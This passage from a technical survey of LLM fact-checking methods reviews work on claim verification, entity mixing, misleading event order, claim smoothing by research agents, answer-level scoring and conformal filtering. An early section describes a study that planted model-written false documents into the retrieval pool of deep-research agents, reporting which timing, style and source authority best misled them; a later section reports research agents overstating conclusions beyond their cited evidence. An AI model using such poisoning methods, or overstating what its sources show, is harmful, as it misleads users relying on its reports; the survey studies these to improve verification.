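
A checker can do every step correctly and still accept a false claim if the source it relies on is wrong. Huang and colleagues search beyond the sources a report cites because those may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. This wider search can correct errors from a bad source, but it can also retrieve other bad sources.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how easily false documents mislead systems that search the web and write reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. They kept only documents that five models with search access all identified as misleading, then added them to the material that the research systems could retrieve. They counted a system as misled on a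 task only if its report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

The tests covered two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. Without false documents, no report reached the false conclusions. With one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports did. Adding more false documents made little difference (the rate peaked at 61.0% with three), and their position in the search results hardly mattered.

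The timing of the documents mattered most. When they entered before the research, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, and when they entered during it, 44.2% did. The rate rose to 85.5% when they entered just before the system wrote the report, probably because little research remained that could have challenged them. The false conclusion was also adopted more often when the documents were written like papers (61.0% of reports) than when they were written like social media posts (37.5%). Documents from seemingly authoritative institutions were more persuasive than those from obscure ones, especially for Google's Gemini Deep Research, where the rates were 54% for authoritative institutions and 8% for obscure ones.

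The experiment deliberately exposed the systems to false documents, so these rates do not measure how often such systems mislead users in practice. The rates may also make the systems look better than they are, because the experiment used only falsehoods that all five models had recognised.

In the defence most relevant to fact-checking, a second agent searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and corrected it. Without any defence, 60% to 76% of DeerFlow's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the language model. The second agent lowered this to between 20% and 58%. The rate was 37% to 57% when the system was instructed in advance to verify its evidence, and 15% to 62% with both defences. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. Checking against independent sources might work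 better, but pages that repeat the same false document are not independent.

### The cost of checking 40 claims

Xie and colleagues published the cost and time of checking 559 claims with SAFE and FIRE, which can be used to estimate both for an answer with 40 claims. With GPT-4o, SAFE cost $6.34 for the model and $2.93 for searches, and took 4.62 hours. That is about 30 seconds per claim and, at about $0.00105 per search, about five searches per claim.

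The estimate below assumes that SAFE makes one model call to rewrite a claim, one to check its relevance, five to write queries and one to reach a verdict. FIRE makes one call per query and one for the verdict. DeepFact-Eval has no fixed number of searches or calls, so its time is a rough estimate based on the text it generates, an average of 18,600 tokens per claim, or 3,500 when it checks claims in groups of ten. This estimate assumes 100 tokens per second and excludes time for searching and reading. All times are for checking claims or groups one after another.

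| Checker | Searches | Model calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE with GPT-4o | 200 | 320 | 20 minutes | $0.66 |
| FIRE with GPT-4o | 41 | 81 | 6 minutes | $0.28 |
| FIRE with GPT-4o-mini | 14 | 54 | 5 minutes | $0.02 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | Varies | Varies | At least 2 hours | $46.40 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 10 | Varies | Varies | At least 23 minutes | $8.40 |

None of the figures include extracting the claims. Xie and colleagues started from ready-made claims, so SAFE's time and cost may also leave out the calls for rewriting claims and checking their relevance. Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE on whole answers and measured 28.7 minutes and $0.49 per answer. The prices are from the time of the tests and will change faster than the number of steps.

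Checking claims in parallel would shorten the wait without lowering the cost. Running ten SAFE checks at a time would cut a full check from 20 minutes to about two, which is still too slow for most conversations. DeepFact-Eval's price makes sense only for a report that someone will use to make an important decision.

The other way to save money is to check fewer claims. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares research reports and verifies only the claims that could affect the comparison. It opens the cited link first and runs a limited search only if it needs more evidence. Verification used about 300,000 recorded tokens per report, while DeepFact-Eval uses about 535,000 for a single claim.

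The savings depend on choosing the right claims, and Wu and colleagues' results don't show whether their system does. The system matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, both with and without feedback from the verification step. But people can prefer a report that contains a false claim, especially if they haven't checked that claim.

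## Checking how the claims fit together

Once a checker has a verdict on every claim, it can count the unsupported ones. This assumes that if the evidence supports each atomic claim, it supports the whole answer. That assumption can fail, as it does when the Harlow answer puts a false "therefore" between two true events. A verifier can check this causal link like any other claim if the extractor preserves it. But many connections have no linking word to extract. Readers infer them, for example by assuming that a biography describes one person or that a story tells events in order.

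### Facts about people who share a name

FActScore checks each fact in a text separately, so it can miss that the facts are about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows this with a biography written by Llama-2-13b-chat, a Meta model from 2023. The biography describes a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man who worked in American football and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so the biography scores 100%, although the man it describes never existed. Checking the citations would not help, because each cited page can support its own sentence.

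Their alternative, D-FActScore, limits the evidence that each fact can use:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts.
2. It puts two facts in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person.
3. The system finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. A verifier checks every fact in the group against that page alone.

The score is the share of facts that pass:

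$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[C_i^* \text{ supports } a]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of facts in text $y$, $A_{y,i}$ is the $i$th of $N$ groups, and $C_i^*$ is the page matched to that group. All the facts in the Hanley biography are in one group, so the system matches them to only one man's page, and the facts about the other man fail.

A text can describe several people with the same name without being wrong. One model's text about Joseph F. Smith described a church president and then, separately, a congressman. It scored 87% on both measures because a reader can tell the two men apart. A biography of the explorer John Hemming gave him the education of two other people with his name, and its score fell from 100% on one measure to 71% on the other.

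To test models, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave each model five passages retrieved for a name and asked for a biography based only on those passages. Human annotators then judged 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
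| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

These models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models mix up one person with another. The change in ranking is still instructive. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it often copied sentences from the passages, but it was worse at telling the people apart.

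An automatic version, which used GPT-3.5 to group the facts, came close to the annotators' count of the people in each biography, but it was too lenient overall. For Llama, the two scores differed by 16 points in the annotators' evaluation and by 9 in the automatic one.

D-FActScore also benefits from Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages are about the same person, for example by matching a professional profile to a list of publications.

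Grouping facts by person does not check any other connection between them. Chiang and Lee give the example of a claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first. Chiang and Lee leave this kind of error to future work.

### True events in a misleading order

The order of two true statements can suggest something false. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses a sentence in which John fights with Marilyn and decides to leave her. Most readers will conclude that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading, even though he did both things.

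The same can happen with longer texts. Suppose an answer said, "Workers repaired the east pier of the Harlow Bridge. A flood damaged it. The bridge closed." All three events are in the record, but a reader would think that the flood undid the repair and that the bridge closed with a damaged pier.

MontageLie, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether checkers can detect deceptive stories made by rearranging true statements, without adding explicit falsehoods. Existing methods had AUCs below 0.65, whether they used a language model to judge the text as a whole or checked it fact by fact. FActScore's AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, because rearranging the facts leaves the list of facts it checks almost unchanged.

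DoveScore, introduced with the benchmark, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts. With an AUC of 0.65, it is clearly better than FActScore but far too unreliable for deciding which answers to trust.

Checking the order of events is difficult because a text can mention them out of order and still be accurate. "The bridge closed in June, two months after a flood" mentions the closure first, but the sequence is clear. A checker has to work out which sequence a reader would understand and compare it with the source. This is still difficult for current models, as results on the LongNovel benchmark showed.

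Newer models can themselves draw false conclusions from true statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that most of 14 models usually accepted conclusions that true statements suggested but did not establish. They also found that checking for direct support improved decisions.

### Comparing relations with the source

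Relation-level checking tests whether an answer and a source agree on who did what to whom. Katwe and colleagues use a grammatical parser to extract subject-verb-object triples. The parser reduces words to their basic forms, so "designed" matches "designs", and marks negated verbs, so "closed" doesn't match "did not close". It skips reporting verbs such as "said", which describe who made a statement rather than what happened.

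They extract triples from an article, a human-written reference summary and a machine-written summary. The part of their method that is closest to detecting unsupported claims is the share of the machine's triples that occur in neither of the other texts:

$$\text{NH} = \frac{|G| - |G \cap (I \cup R)|}{|G|}$$

$G$, $I$ and $R$ are the triples from the machine's summary, the article and the reference summary. If the machine's summary has ten triples and seven of them occur in the article or the reference summary, NH is 0.3.

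Katwe and colleagues combine this number with five others in a Relation Hallucination Index, on which a higher score is better. The index is less suitable for finding unsupported claims because it also measures how well a summary selects its material. For example, the score falls when a summary includes a relation that is in the article but not in the reference summary. Human summaries scored 0.92 on one collection of news articles, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for four older models. But the human summaries were also the references, so they matched perfectly on part of the index by definition.

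Exact matching would cause many false alarms. Judging from the published scores, only about 17% of the triples in human summaries matched one from the article in that collection, and about 60% did in another. Some human summaries add facts, but different wording and parsing mistakes probably explain many of the mismatches.

The method also depends on good claim extraction. The published algorithm produces no triple from "Ruth Adler designed it" because it discards pronouns. If an extractor first rewrites the sentence as "Ruth Adler designed the Harlow Bridge", the algorithm produces (adler, design, bridge), which doesn't match the record's (reid, design, bridge). Similarly, the algorithm finds no relation in "The bridge therefore closed that June", but it can extract one from "The flood damage caused the closure".

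A language model can compare meanings instead of exact words, which avoids some of these problems. But it may stop once it has confirmed the most obvious part of a claim. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, call this salient-constraint checking. Suppose a medical report says that 12 of 100 patients in one group had side effects, and 10 of 50 in a second. The claim is that 12 patients in the first group had side effects, a higher rate than in the second. The number 12 is easy to confirm. To see that the comparison is false, the model has to calculate the two rates, 12% and 20%, from four numbers.

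To test this, Liu and colleagues started with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each one, they mapped the directly observable facts, the relationships that connect them and the conclusions that follow. They then changed a relationship or conclusion while leaving the observable facts intact, and people removed any resulting claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true. About 200 false claims remained for each type of source. The table shows the share of false claims that models rejected. "Simple" claims contain one obvious error, such as a wrong number, and "combined" claims have the error in a less obvious part:

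| Model | Clinical trials: simple / combined | Tables: simple / combined | Charts: simple / combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 89% | 93% / 91% | 93% / 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% / 86% | 93% / 90% | 95% / 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87% / 74% | 89% / 74% | 87% / 61% |

All eight commercial models in the study rejected fewer of the combined errors than of the simple ones, for every type of source. The drop was small for some models, but that may be because they were stricter overall. GPT-5.4 accepted 56% of the true claims about charts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 53%, compared with 76% for Gemini.

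Liu and colleagues then listed the relevant facts separately for the models. This did not consistently improve the results, so finding the facts was not the main problem. Explaining how the facts were related did help, and when the models also received the correct overall conclusions, they caught nearly all the false claims about trials and tables.

Gemini rejected more false claims when told to list the parts of each claim and require support for every part, but it also rejected more true ones. Splitting the claims therefore made the model more cautious but no better at combining facts. Writing out the intermediate relationship before judging the claim, such as "12% in the first group, 20% in the second", would probably help a checker more.

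### Conclusions stronger than their evidence

Research reports combine many findings into a few conclusions. A conclusion can have some support in the cited documents and still be too strong, because other findings in the same documents limit it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. They measure it with SmoothScore, which works in five steps:

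1. GPT-5-mini extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It copies whole passages, including any hedges and conditions, instead of splitting them into atomic claims.
2. Two agents read every document that the report cites. The support agent collects quotations that support the conclusion, and the skeptic agent collects quotations that contradict or limit it.
3. The model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost, and merges duplicates.
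4. It assigns each quotation to an aspect according to its topic, so that evidence for and against the same point appears together.
5. GPT-5 grades the conclusion by the smallest change that would make it match the evidence.

The grades run from 1 to 5:

| Grade | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the general direction |
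| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace it with a different conclusion |

The grade depends on how the quotations bear on the claim, not on how many support or oppose it. For example, one report predicted that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 quotations supporting this prediction and 77 opposing or limiting it. It still got a 2, because it allowed for other methods and most of the objections only narrowed where it applied.

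Another report concluded that one way of building models that handle both text and images was more promising than its main rival. Some of the cited studies supported this, but others found that the rival or a mixture of the two worked as well or better. The conclusion got a 4 because a faithful version would have to present the evidence as mixed. A verifier that looked only for a supporting document could have accepted the conclusion.

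Singha Roy and colleagues applied SmoothScore to reports from seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. The ranges below cover the four datasets:

| System | Average grade | Conclusions graded 3 or higher | Conclusions graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
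| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 2.49–2.70 | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open model) | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 23–35% |

Even the best systems therefore overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions so much that adding a caveat would not fix them. Gemini cited the most documents and wrote the longest reports, but the number of documents alone doesn't explain its result, because within a single system, reports that cited more documents were not noticeably more smoothed.

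Some of the overstated conclusions join separate findings, as the false "therefore" does. One report claimed that using three techniques together would keep a very large model fast. The cited studies showed that each technique could reduce the computation needed in some settings, but none tested the combination. Other conclusions left out the conditions of an experiment or used words such as "definitively" where the documents used more cautious wording.

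GPT-5's grades matched a person's only moderately well, but about as well as another person's did. Two of the researchers graded 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5 gave the same grade as the first researcher 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time.

Agreement was weaker on which conclusions had a serious problem, meaning a grade of 3 or higher. The first researcher agreed with 62% of GPT-5's serious flags and considered the rest minor or unnecessary.

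The differences between systems may also be smaller than the table suggests. The researcher and GPT-5 ranked the three systems behind the 73 conclusions, Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini, in the same order. But the average gap between Luna and Gemini was 0.75 in the researcher's grades and 1.33 in GPT-5's. Two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the same ranking but graded more harshly, so grades from different judges are not comparable.

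One likely cause of smoothing is that systems often cite pages they have not opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, though Sonnet's search results may have included some page text. A search result may contain a study's main finding and leave out its limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving the two models the full text of the documents they had cited. They also tried instructions to state the conditions of each result, to mention disagreements and to avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion. The table gives the share of conclusions graded 3 or higher:

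| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped a little, and together they removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. The reports also became longer, so the improvement did not come from writing less. It makes sense that the two changes work best together, because a model can't include a limitation it was never given.

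SmoothScore grades a conclusion only against the documents the report cites. A high grade therefore means the report did not justify its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The method also extracts only the main conclusions, so it would miss a wrong date in a supporting paragraph. It complements claim-by-claim checking but cannot replace it.

### True in every part but still misleading

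Without the word "therefore", the Harlow answer would read, "In April 1968 a flood damaged its east pier. The bridge closed that June." Both sentences are true, in the right order and about the same bridge. Most readers would still conclude that the flood closed the bridge, partly because the answer omits the repair in May and the tunnel that replaced the bridge.

Logical checks can miss such cases even when they work perfectly. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the evidence is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs will rise for either France or some other European countries, because an "or" statement is true if either side is true. But a reader of the second statement will think that other countries might face higher tariffs, which nothing in the evidence suggests. *SoK* similarly distinguishes whether a conclusion follows from its evidence, which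 depends on meaning, from whether it misleads, which depends on how people understand it. Splitting a text into separate claims can therefore keep each claim true but lose what they imply together.

Chan and colleagues propose checking a statement's implications too. A language model would list what readers are likely to infer from the statement, and the checker would test each inference against the evidence. The statement's score would be the share of inferences that pass. For the two Harlow sentences, the list might include "The flood damage caused the closure" and "The pier was still damaged in June", and the record contradicts both.

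This is a proposal without an experiment, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent inferences or list irrelevant ones. The score also depends on how many inferences the model lists, so one false inference gives a score of 50% if the model lists two but 90% if it lists ten. Showing the reader the inference that failed would be more useful.

Omissions need a different comparison, because a list of the answer's claims does not include what the answer left out. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a test for when language models discuss a news article and lose some of its facts. A model receives all the article's facts and the subset that survived, then decides whether the subset would probably give readers a significantly wrong understanding of the event. The remaining facts can mislead even if there are many of them, especially if the lost ones were caveats or counterevidence.

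It is debatable whether a misleading answer with no false statements should count as unsupported. One objection to counting it is that readers infer different things from the same text. If a checker flagged every possible misreading, its false positive rate would rise, and writers would have to add caveats to sentences that almost nobody misunderstands. It could also seem unfair to call an answer unsupported when its source confirms every sentence.

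On the other hand, people act on what they take an answer to mean. An engineer who reads the two Harlow sentences might inspect similar bridges for flood damage, as if the answer had included the word "therefore". Ignoring implications would also let a model avoid detection by omitting linking words, even though readers would form the same false belief.

A reasonable rule is to count an implied statement as an unsupported claim if most readers would infer it and the checker can write it down as a specific claim that the evidence does not support. This fits Rashkin and colleagues' test of source support, which already depends on what an ordinary listener would understand. An omission that creates no particular false belief, such as leaving the colour of the bridge out of the Harlow answer, makes the answer incomplete rather than unsupported.

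However, implied claims should have their own label, because correcting a false implication usually means adding a sentence, such as "Workers repaired the pier in May," rather than replacing a detail such as a date. A separate label would also let people measure how often annotators agree about implications, which is probably less often than they agree about dates.

### Checking the end of the Harlow Bridge answer

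The last two sentences of the original answer are "The bridge therefore closed that June" and "Bridges of this type cannot withstand floods". With the archive record as evidence, the checks would probably give these results:

| Check | The closure | The generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Group facts by entity | Passes, because the flood and the closure concern the same bridge | Fails, because the record covers one bridge and the claim covers a whole type |
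| Compare the order of events | Passes, because the flood came before the closure | Doesn't apply |
| Compare relations | Fails, because the record gives the tunnel as the reason | Fails, because the record contains no such relation |
| Grade the conclusion | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Check what readers would infer | "The pier was still damaged in June" fails | "The Harlow Bridge was beyond repair after the flood" fails |

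The order check passes the false causal claim because the flood did come before the closure, as a cause would have to. Only a check of the reason for the closure can reject the claim, and only if the extractor has kept the causal link or the checker has written down the implication.

For the generalisation, the support agent would find that a flood damaged the pier. The skeptic agent would find that workers repaired it within weeks and that the bridge closed for another reason. A faithful conclusion would be that a flood damaged one bridge of this type and workers repaired it. A judge who considers this a completely different conclusion would give the original a 5, while one who thinks it still includes the original's idea that floods can damage such bridges might give the original a 4.

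Whether the checker accepts the generalisation also depends on how widely it searches. If it found engineering studies showing that most bridges of this type fail in floods, it could reasonably accept a weaker version of the claim. The answer's own argument would be no better, because it would still rest on a single bridge that survived.

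## Reaching a verdict on the whole answer

Checking claims and the links between them produces a list of findings. Someone deciding whether to publish an answer, or which of two models to use, also needs a verdict on the whole answer. A checker can calculate that verdict from the findings, or a judge model can read the answer with its sources and decide directly.

### Four ways to combine smaller verdicts

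The simplest score for an answer $y$ is its highest token score, $\max_t s_t$.

A checker with claim verdicts can instead use the share of claims that are supported, as FActScore does. If $S$ of $n$ claims are supported, the share is

$$P(y) = \frac{S}{n}$$

An answer with one correct claim gets a perfect share, however little it tells the reader. When Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, they added a measure of coverage. It sets a target of $K$ supported claims and combines progress towards that target with the share:

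$$R_K(y) = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y) + R_K(y)}$$

The fourth rule fails an answer that has at least one serious error:

$$V(y) = \max_i u_i g_i$$

Here $u_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is unsupported, and $g_i$ is 1 if an error in that claim would be serious. The answer fails if $V(y)$ is 1.

These rules can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose answer A has 20 claims and one error, a false causal link that would change a reader's decision. None of its tokens scores above 0.6. Answer B has 40 claims and four minor errors, including a wrong year with a token score of 0.9.

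| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token score | 0.60 | 0.90 | A |
| Share of supported claims | 95% | 90% | A |
| $F_1@20$ | 0.950 | 0.947 | A |
| $F_1@40$ | 0.63 | 0.90 | B |
| At least one serious error | Yes | No | B |

Changing $K$ from 20 to 40 reverses the ranking, so a score that rewards coverage is hard to interpret without knowing $K$. The last rule requires someone to decide which errors are serious, and that depends on the reader. A wrong opening year hardly matters to a tourist but could matter a great deal to a historian.

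### Highest token scores against answer-level detectors

*CORTEX* tests the first rule against detectors trained to judge whole answers. Its detector runs each answer through an open model twice, with and without the retrieved documents, and measures how the hidden state of each token changes:

$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i^{\text{no-ref}}$$

The documents should affect supported tokens more consistently than unsupported ones. A later token may depend on the documents only through an earlier part of the answer, so a second feature accounts for this indirect influence. A classifier then turns both features into a score for each token.

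The test used two collections of answers, the question-answering part of RAGTruth and HalluRAG, and three open models to read them. RAGLens and SAPLMA, the strongest competitors, also use a model's internal states. The AUCs for whole answers were:

| Answers | Model reading them | Highest token score | RAGLens | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.896 | 0.901 | 0.886 |
| RAGTruth | Qwen3-8B | 0.908 | 0.881 | 0.860 |
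| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.891 | 0.882 | 0.808 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.891 | 0.848 |
| HalluRAG | Qwen3-8B | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.870 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.863 |

The *CORTEX* detector was the best at finding faulty tokens in all six combinations, but in four of them at least one competitor was better at judging whole answers. Most of the gaps are small. The competitors may have benefited from signals that no single token score contains, or from training on whole-answer labels, whereas *CORTEX* was trained only on token labels.

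The maximum is also sensitive to noise, since one stray high score can make the detector reject a correct answer. The detector therefore smooths its scores by assuming that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label. With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, smoothing raised the answer-level AUC from 0.901 to 0.908. The best smoothing was weaker for judging answers than for locating errors, probably because heavy smoothing can flatten the peak from a one-word error.

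### How small error rates add up

A rule that fails an answer for any error becomes very strict as answers get longer. If each of $n$ claims is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - p^n$$

If 97% of claims are right and errors are independent, an answer with 40 claims has a $1 - 0.97^{40}$, or about 70%, chance of containing at least one error, even though the average answer has only 1.2 errors.

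False alarms add up in the same way. If a checker wrongly flags a share $f$ of supported claims, the chance that it flags a fully correct answer is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A checker with a false positive rate of 2% per claim flags about 55% of fully correct 40-claim answers. To flag only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.13% per claim.

Suppose this checker also catches 80% of unsupported claims. For 1,000 answers, the expected results are approximately:

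| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 666 | 38 | 704 |
| Fully correct answers | 164 | 132 | 296 |

The checker flags 83% of the answers, and 80% of those contain an error, compared with 70% of all answers, so a flag on an answer adds little information. The absence of a flag is more informative, but 22% of the unflagged answers still contain an error. Claim-level flags are more useful than answer-level flags because they show which text needs checking.

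### When errors cluster

Errors in real answers are not independent. A model may be accurate on one topic and unreliable on another, or it may get a person's profession wrong at the start and then add false career details to match. This clustering leaves the average number of errors per answer unchanged but concentrates the errors in fewer answers.

Suppose 90% of answers are on familiar topics, where 99% of claims are right, and 10% are on unfamiliar topics, where 79% are right. Overall, 97% of claims are still right. If errors are independent within each answer, the share of 40-claim answers with an error is

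$$0.9\,(1 - 0.99^{40}) + 0.1\,(1 - 0.79^{40}) \approx 0.40$$

The share of answers containing an error is 40% instead of 70%. In the most extreme case, where all the claims in an answer are right or wrong together, the share is only 3%. Dependence can also raise the share. If a model made one or two errors in every answer, averaging 1.2, every answer would contain an error even though 97% of claims were right.

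False alarms cluster when one failure, such as a search that finds nothing about the topic, affects many claims. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 0.5% of supported claims in 95% of answers and 30.5% in the other 5%, where its search fails. Its average false positive rate is still 2%, but it now flags about 22% of fully correct answers instead of 55%. The claim-level rate does not determine the rate for whole answers, so developers have to measure false alarms on whole answers.

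The error rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model from late 2025, depends on whether claims or whole answers are counted. According to the online magazine Aigazine, OpenAI's system card reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. If errors were independent and all of them were major, answers with about seven claims would produce these two rates. If the answers were longer, errors must have clustered or many of them must have been minor, but the two rates are not enough to tell which.

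### Giving a judge the whole answer

A judge model gives one verdict however many claims an answer contains, so its false alarms do not accumulate with each claim. It also needs no extracted list of claims, so it cannot lose a "therefore" during extraction. Given the Harlow answer and the archive record, a judge could detect both the false reason for the closure and the generalization from one bridge to every bridge of its type.

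FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, uses judges in this way. A model receives a request and a document of up to about 32,000 tokens, and must answer from the document. Judge models then decide whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. The answer must pass both tests, so a short reply that avoids the question fails.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that 69.0% (±2.1 points) of answers from Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model overall at the time, passed this test. The share of supported claims could be much higher. If every answer had 40 independent claims and failed only because of unsupported ones, 69% of answers would pass when 99.1% of claims were supported. The 31% failure rate is also not a hallucination rate, because an answer can fail for not addressing the request. Google has since released newer models,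 so the score is a poor guide to current performance.

A judge can overlook a small error in a long text because most of the text is right. To find one wrong year among 40 claims, the judge must compare that year with one line of a long document. Liu and colleagues found that models can stop after confirming the obvious part of a single claim, and an answer with 40 claims gives them many more chances to do so. A judge that sees the whole text can still miss faulty connections, as the poor results on rearranged stories in MontageLie show.

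A bare verdict of "supported" also doesn't show which claims the judge compared with the sources. Asking the judge to list every claim with a supporting passage would show this, but would bring back the problems of extraction. A practical compromise is to check details claim by claim and have a judge look only for false links, missing conditions and conclusions that go too far.

The scoring scale also affects what an average can show. In *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026), a judge labeled answers as supported (1 point), partially supported (0.5), uncertain (0.25) or unsupported (0). When GPT-4o-mini answered from text and images, its average score was 0.908 if the retrieved text was accurate and 0.490 if it was false. An average near 0.5 could mean that nearly every answer was partially supported, or that half were supported and half were unsupported. Readers would need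 the number of answers with each label to tell the difference.

The judge in that experiment compared every answer with trusted evidence, not with the passages the system had retrieved. If it had used the false passages, it could have approved answers that repeated them. Six other judges gave different absolute scores on a sample of 512 answers, but the main method kept its advantage over two simpler ones. Scores from one judge are therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for estimating how often a system is right.

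### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

A system can also delete doubtful claims instead of failing the whole answer. Conformal filtering does this with a threshold chosen so that, under certain assumptions, a stated share of the filtered answers contain no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, describe the steps:

1. Collect answers to a set of calibration questions, split them into claims and label each claim as factual or not.
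2. Score every claim, with higher scores for claims that seem better supported.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is factual.
4. Put these thresholds in order and choose one according to the acceptable error rate $\alpha$.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the chosen threshold, and merge them into a text.

If a calibration answer has a true claim scored 0.9, a false one scored 0.7 and a true one scored 0.6, its threshold is 0.7. The filter would keep the first claim and remove the other two, even though the third is true.

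With $n$ calibration answers, the system uses the threshold at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest. For 19 answers and an acceptable error rate of 10%, that is the 18th. The new answer has a threshold of its own, which nobody knows. If the new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 18th of the calibration thresholds, and whenever that is so, every claim that the system keeps is factual. In general,

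$$P\big(\text{every retained claim is factual}\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee covers whole answers, so users do not have to multiply claim-level error rates or assume that errors are independent. But it holds only on average over questions, so a system could meet a 90% target overall and still fail on most questions about bridges, if such questions were rare enough.

The usual measure counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims. Suppose filtering empties 60 of 100 answers, and 32 of the other 40 are fully factual. The usual measure gives 92%, although only 80% of the non-empty answers are fully factual. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure the share of answers that are not empty, and the factuality of those answers alone. Another measure, sufficient correctness, records whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

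The researchers tested the method on biographies, maths problems and questions from search-engine users. Every system received a reference text that contained what it needed, so the results don't cover retrieval failures. At strict targets, filtering removed many true claims and often left little or nothing. Larger language models were not consistently better at scoring the claims. On the biographies, a small entailment model matched or beat them. The researchers estimate that it needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to process the same amount of text.

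The guarantee also did not always hold when Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. Some entailment scorers still met the target, but only by discarding many more true claims, and they did not meet it consistently with other models.

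In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers then came out empty. A developer would have to know in advance roughly how many such errors to expect, and would need new calibration data after changing the model, the prompts or the way of splitting claims.

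Even a filter that meets its target can make an answer misleading, because the guarantee covers claims one at a time. If the filter removed the claim about the repair from a correct account of the Harlow Bridge, every remaining claim would be true, but readers would probably blame the flood for the closure.

### Raising a score without improving the answer

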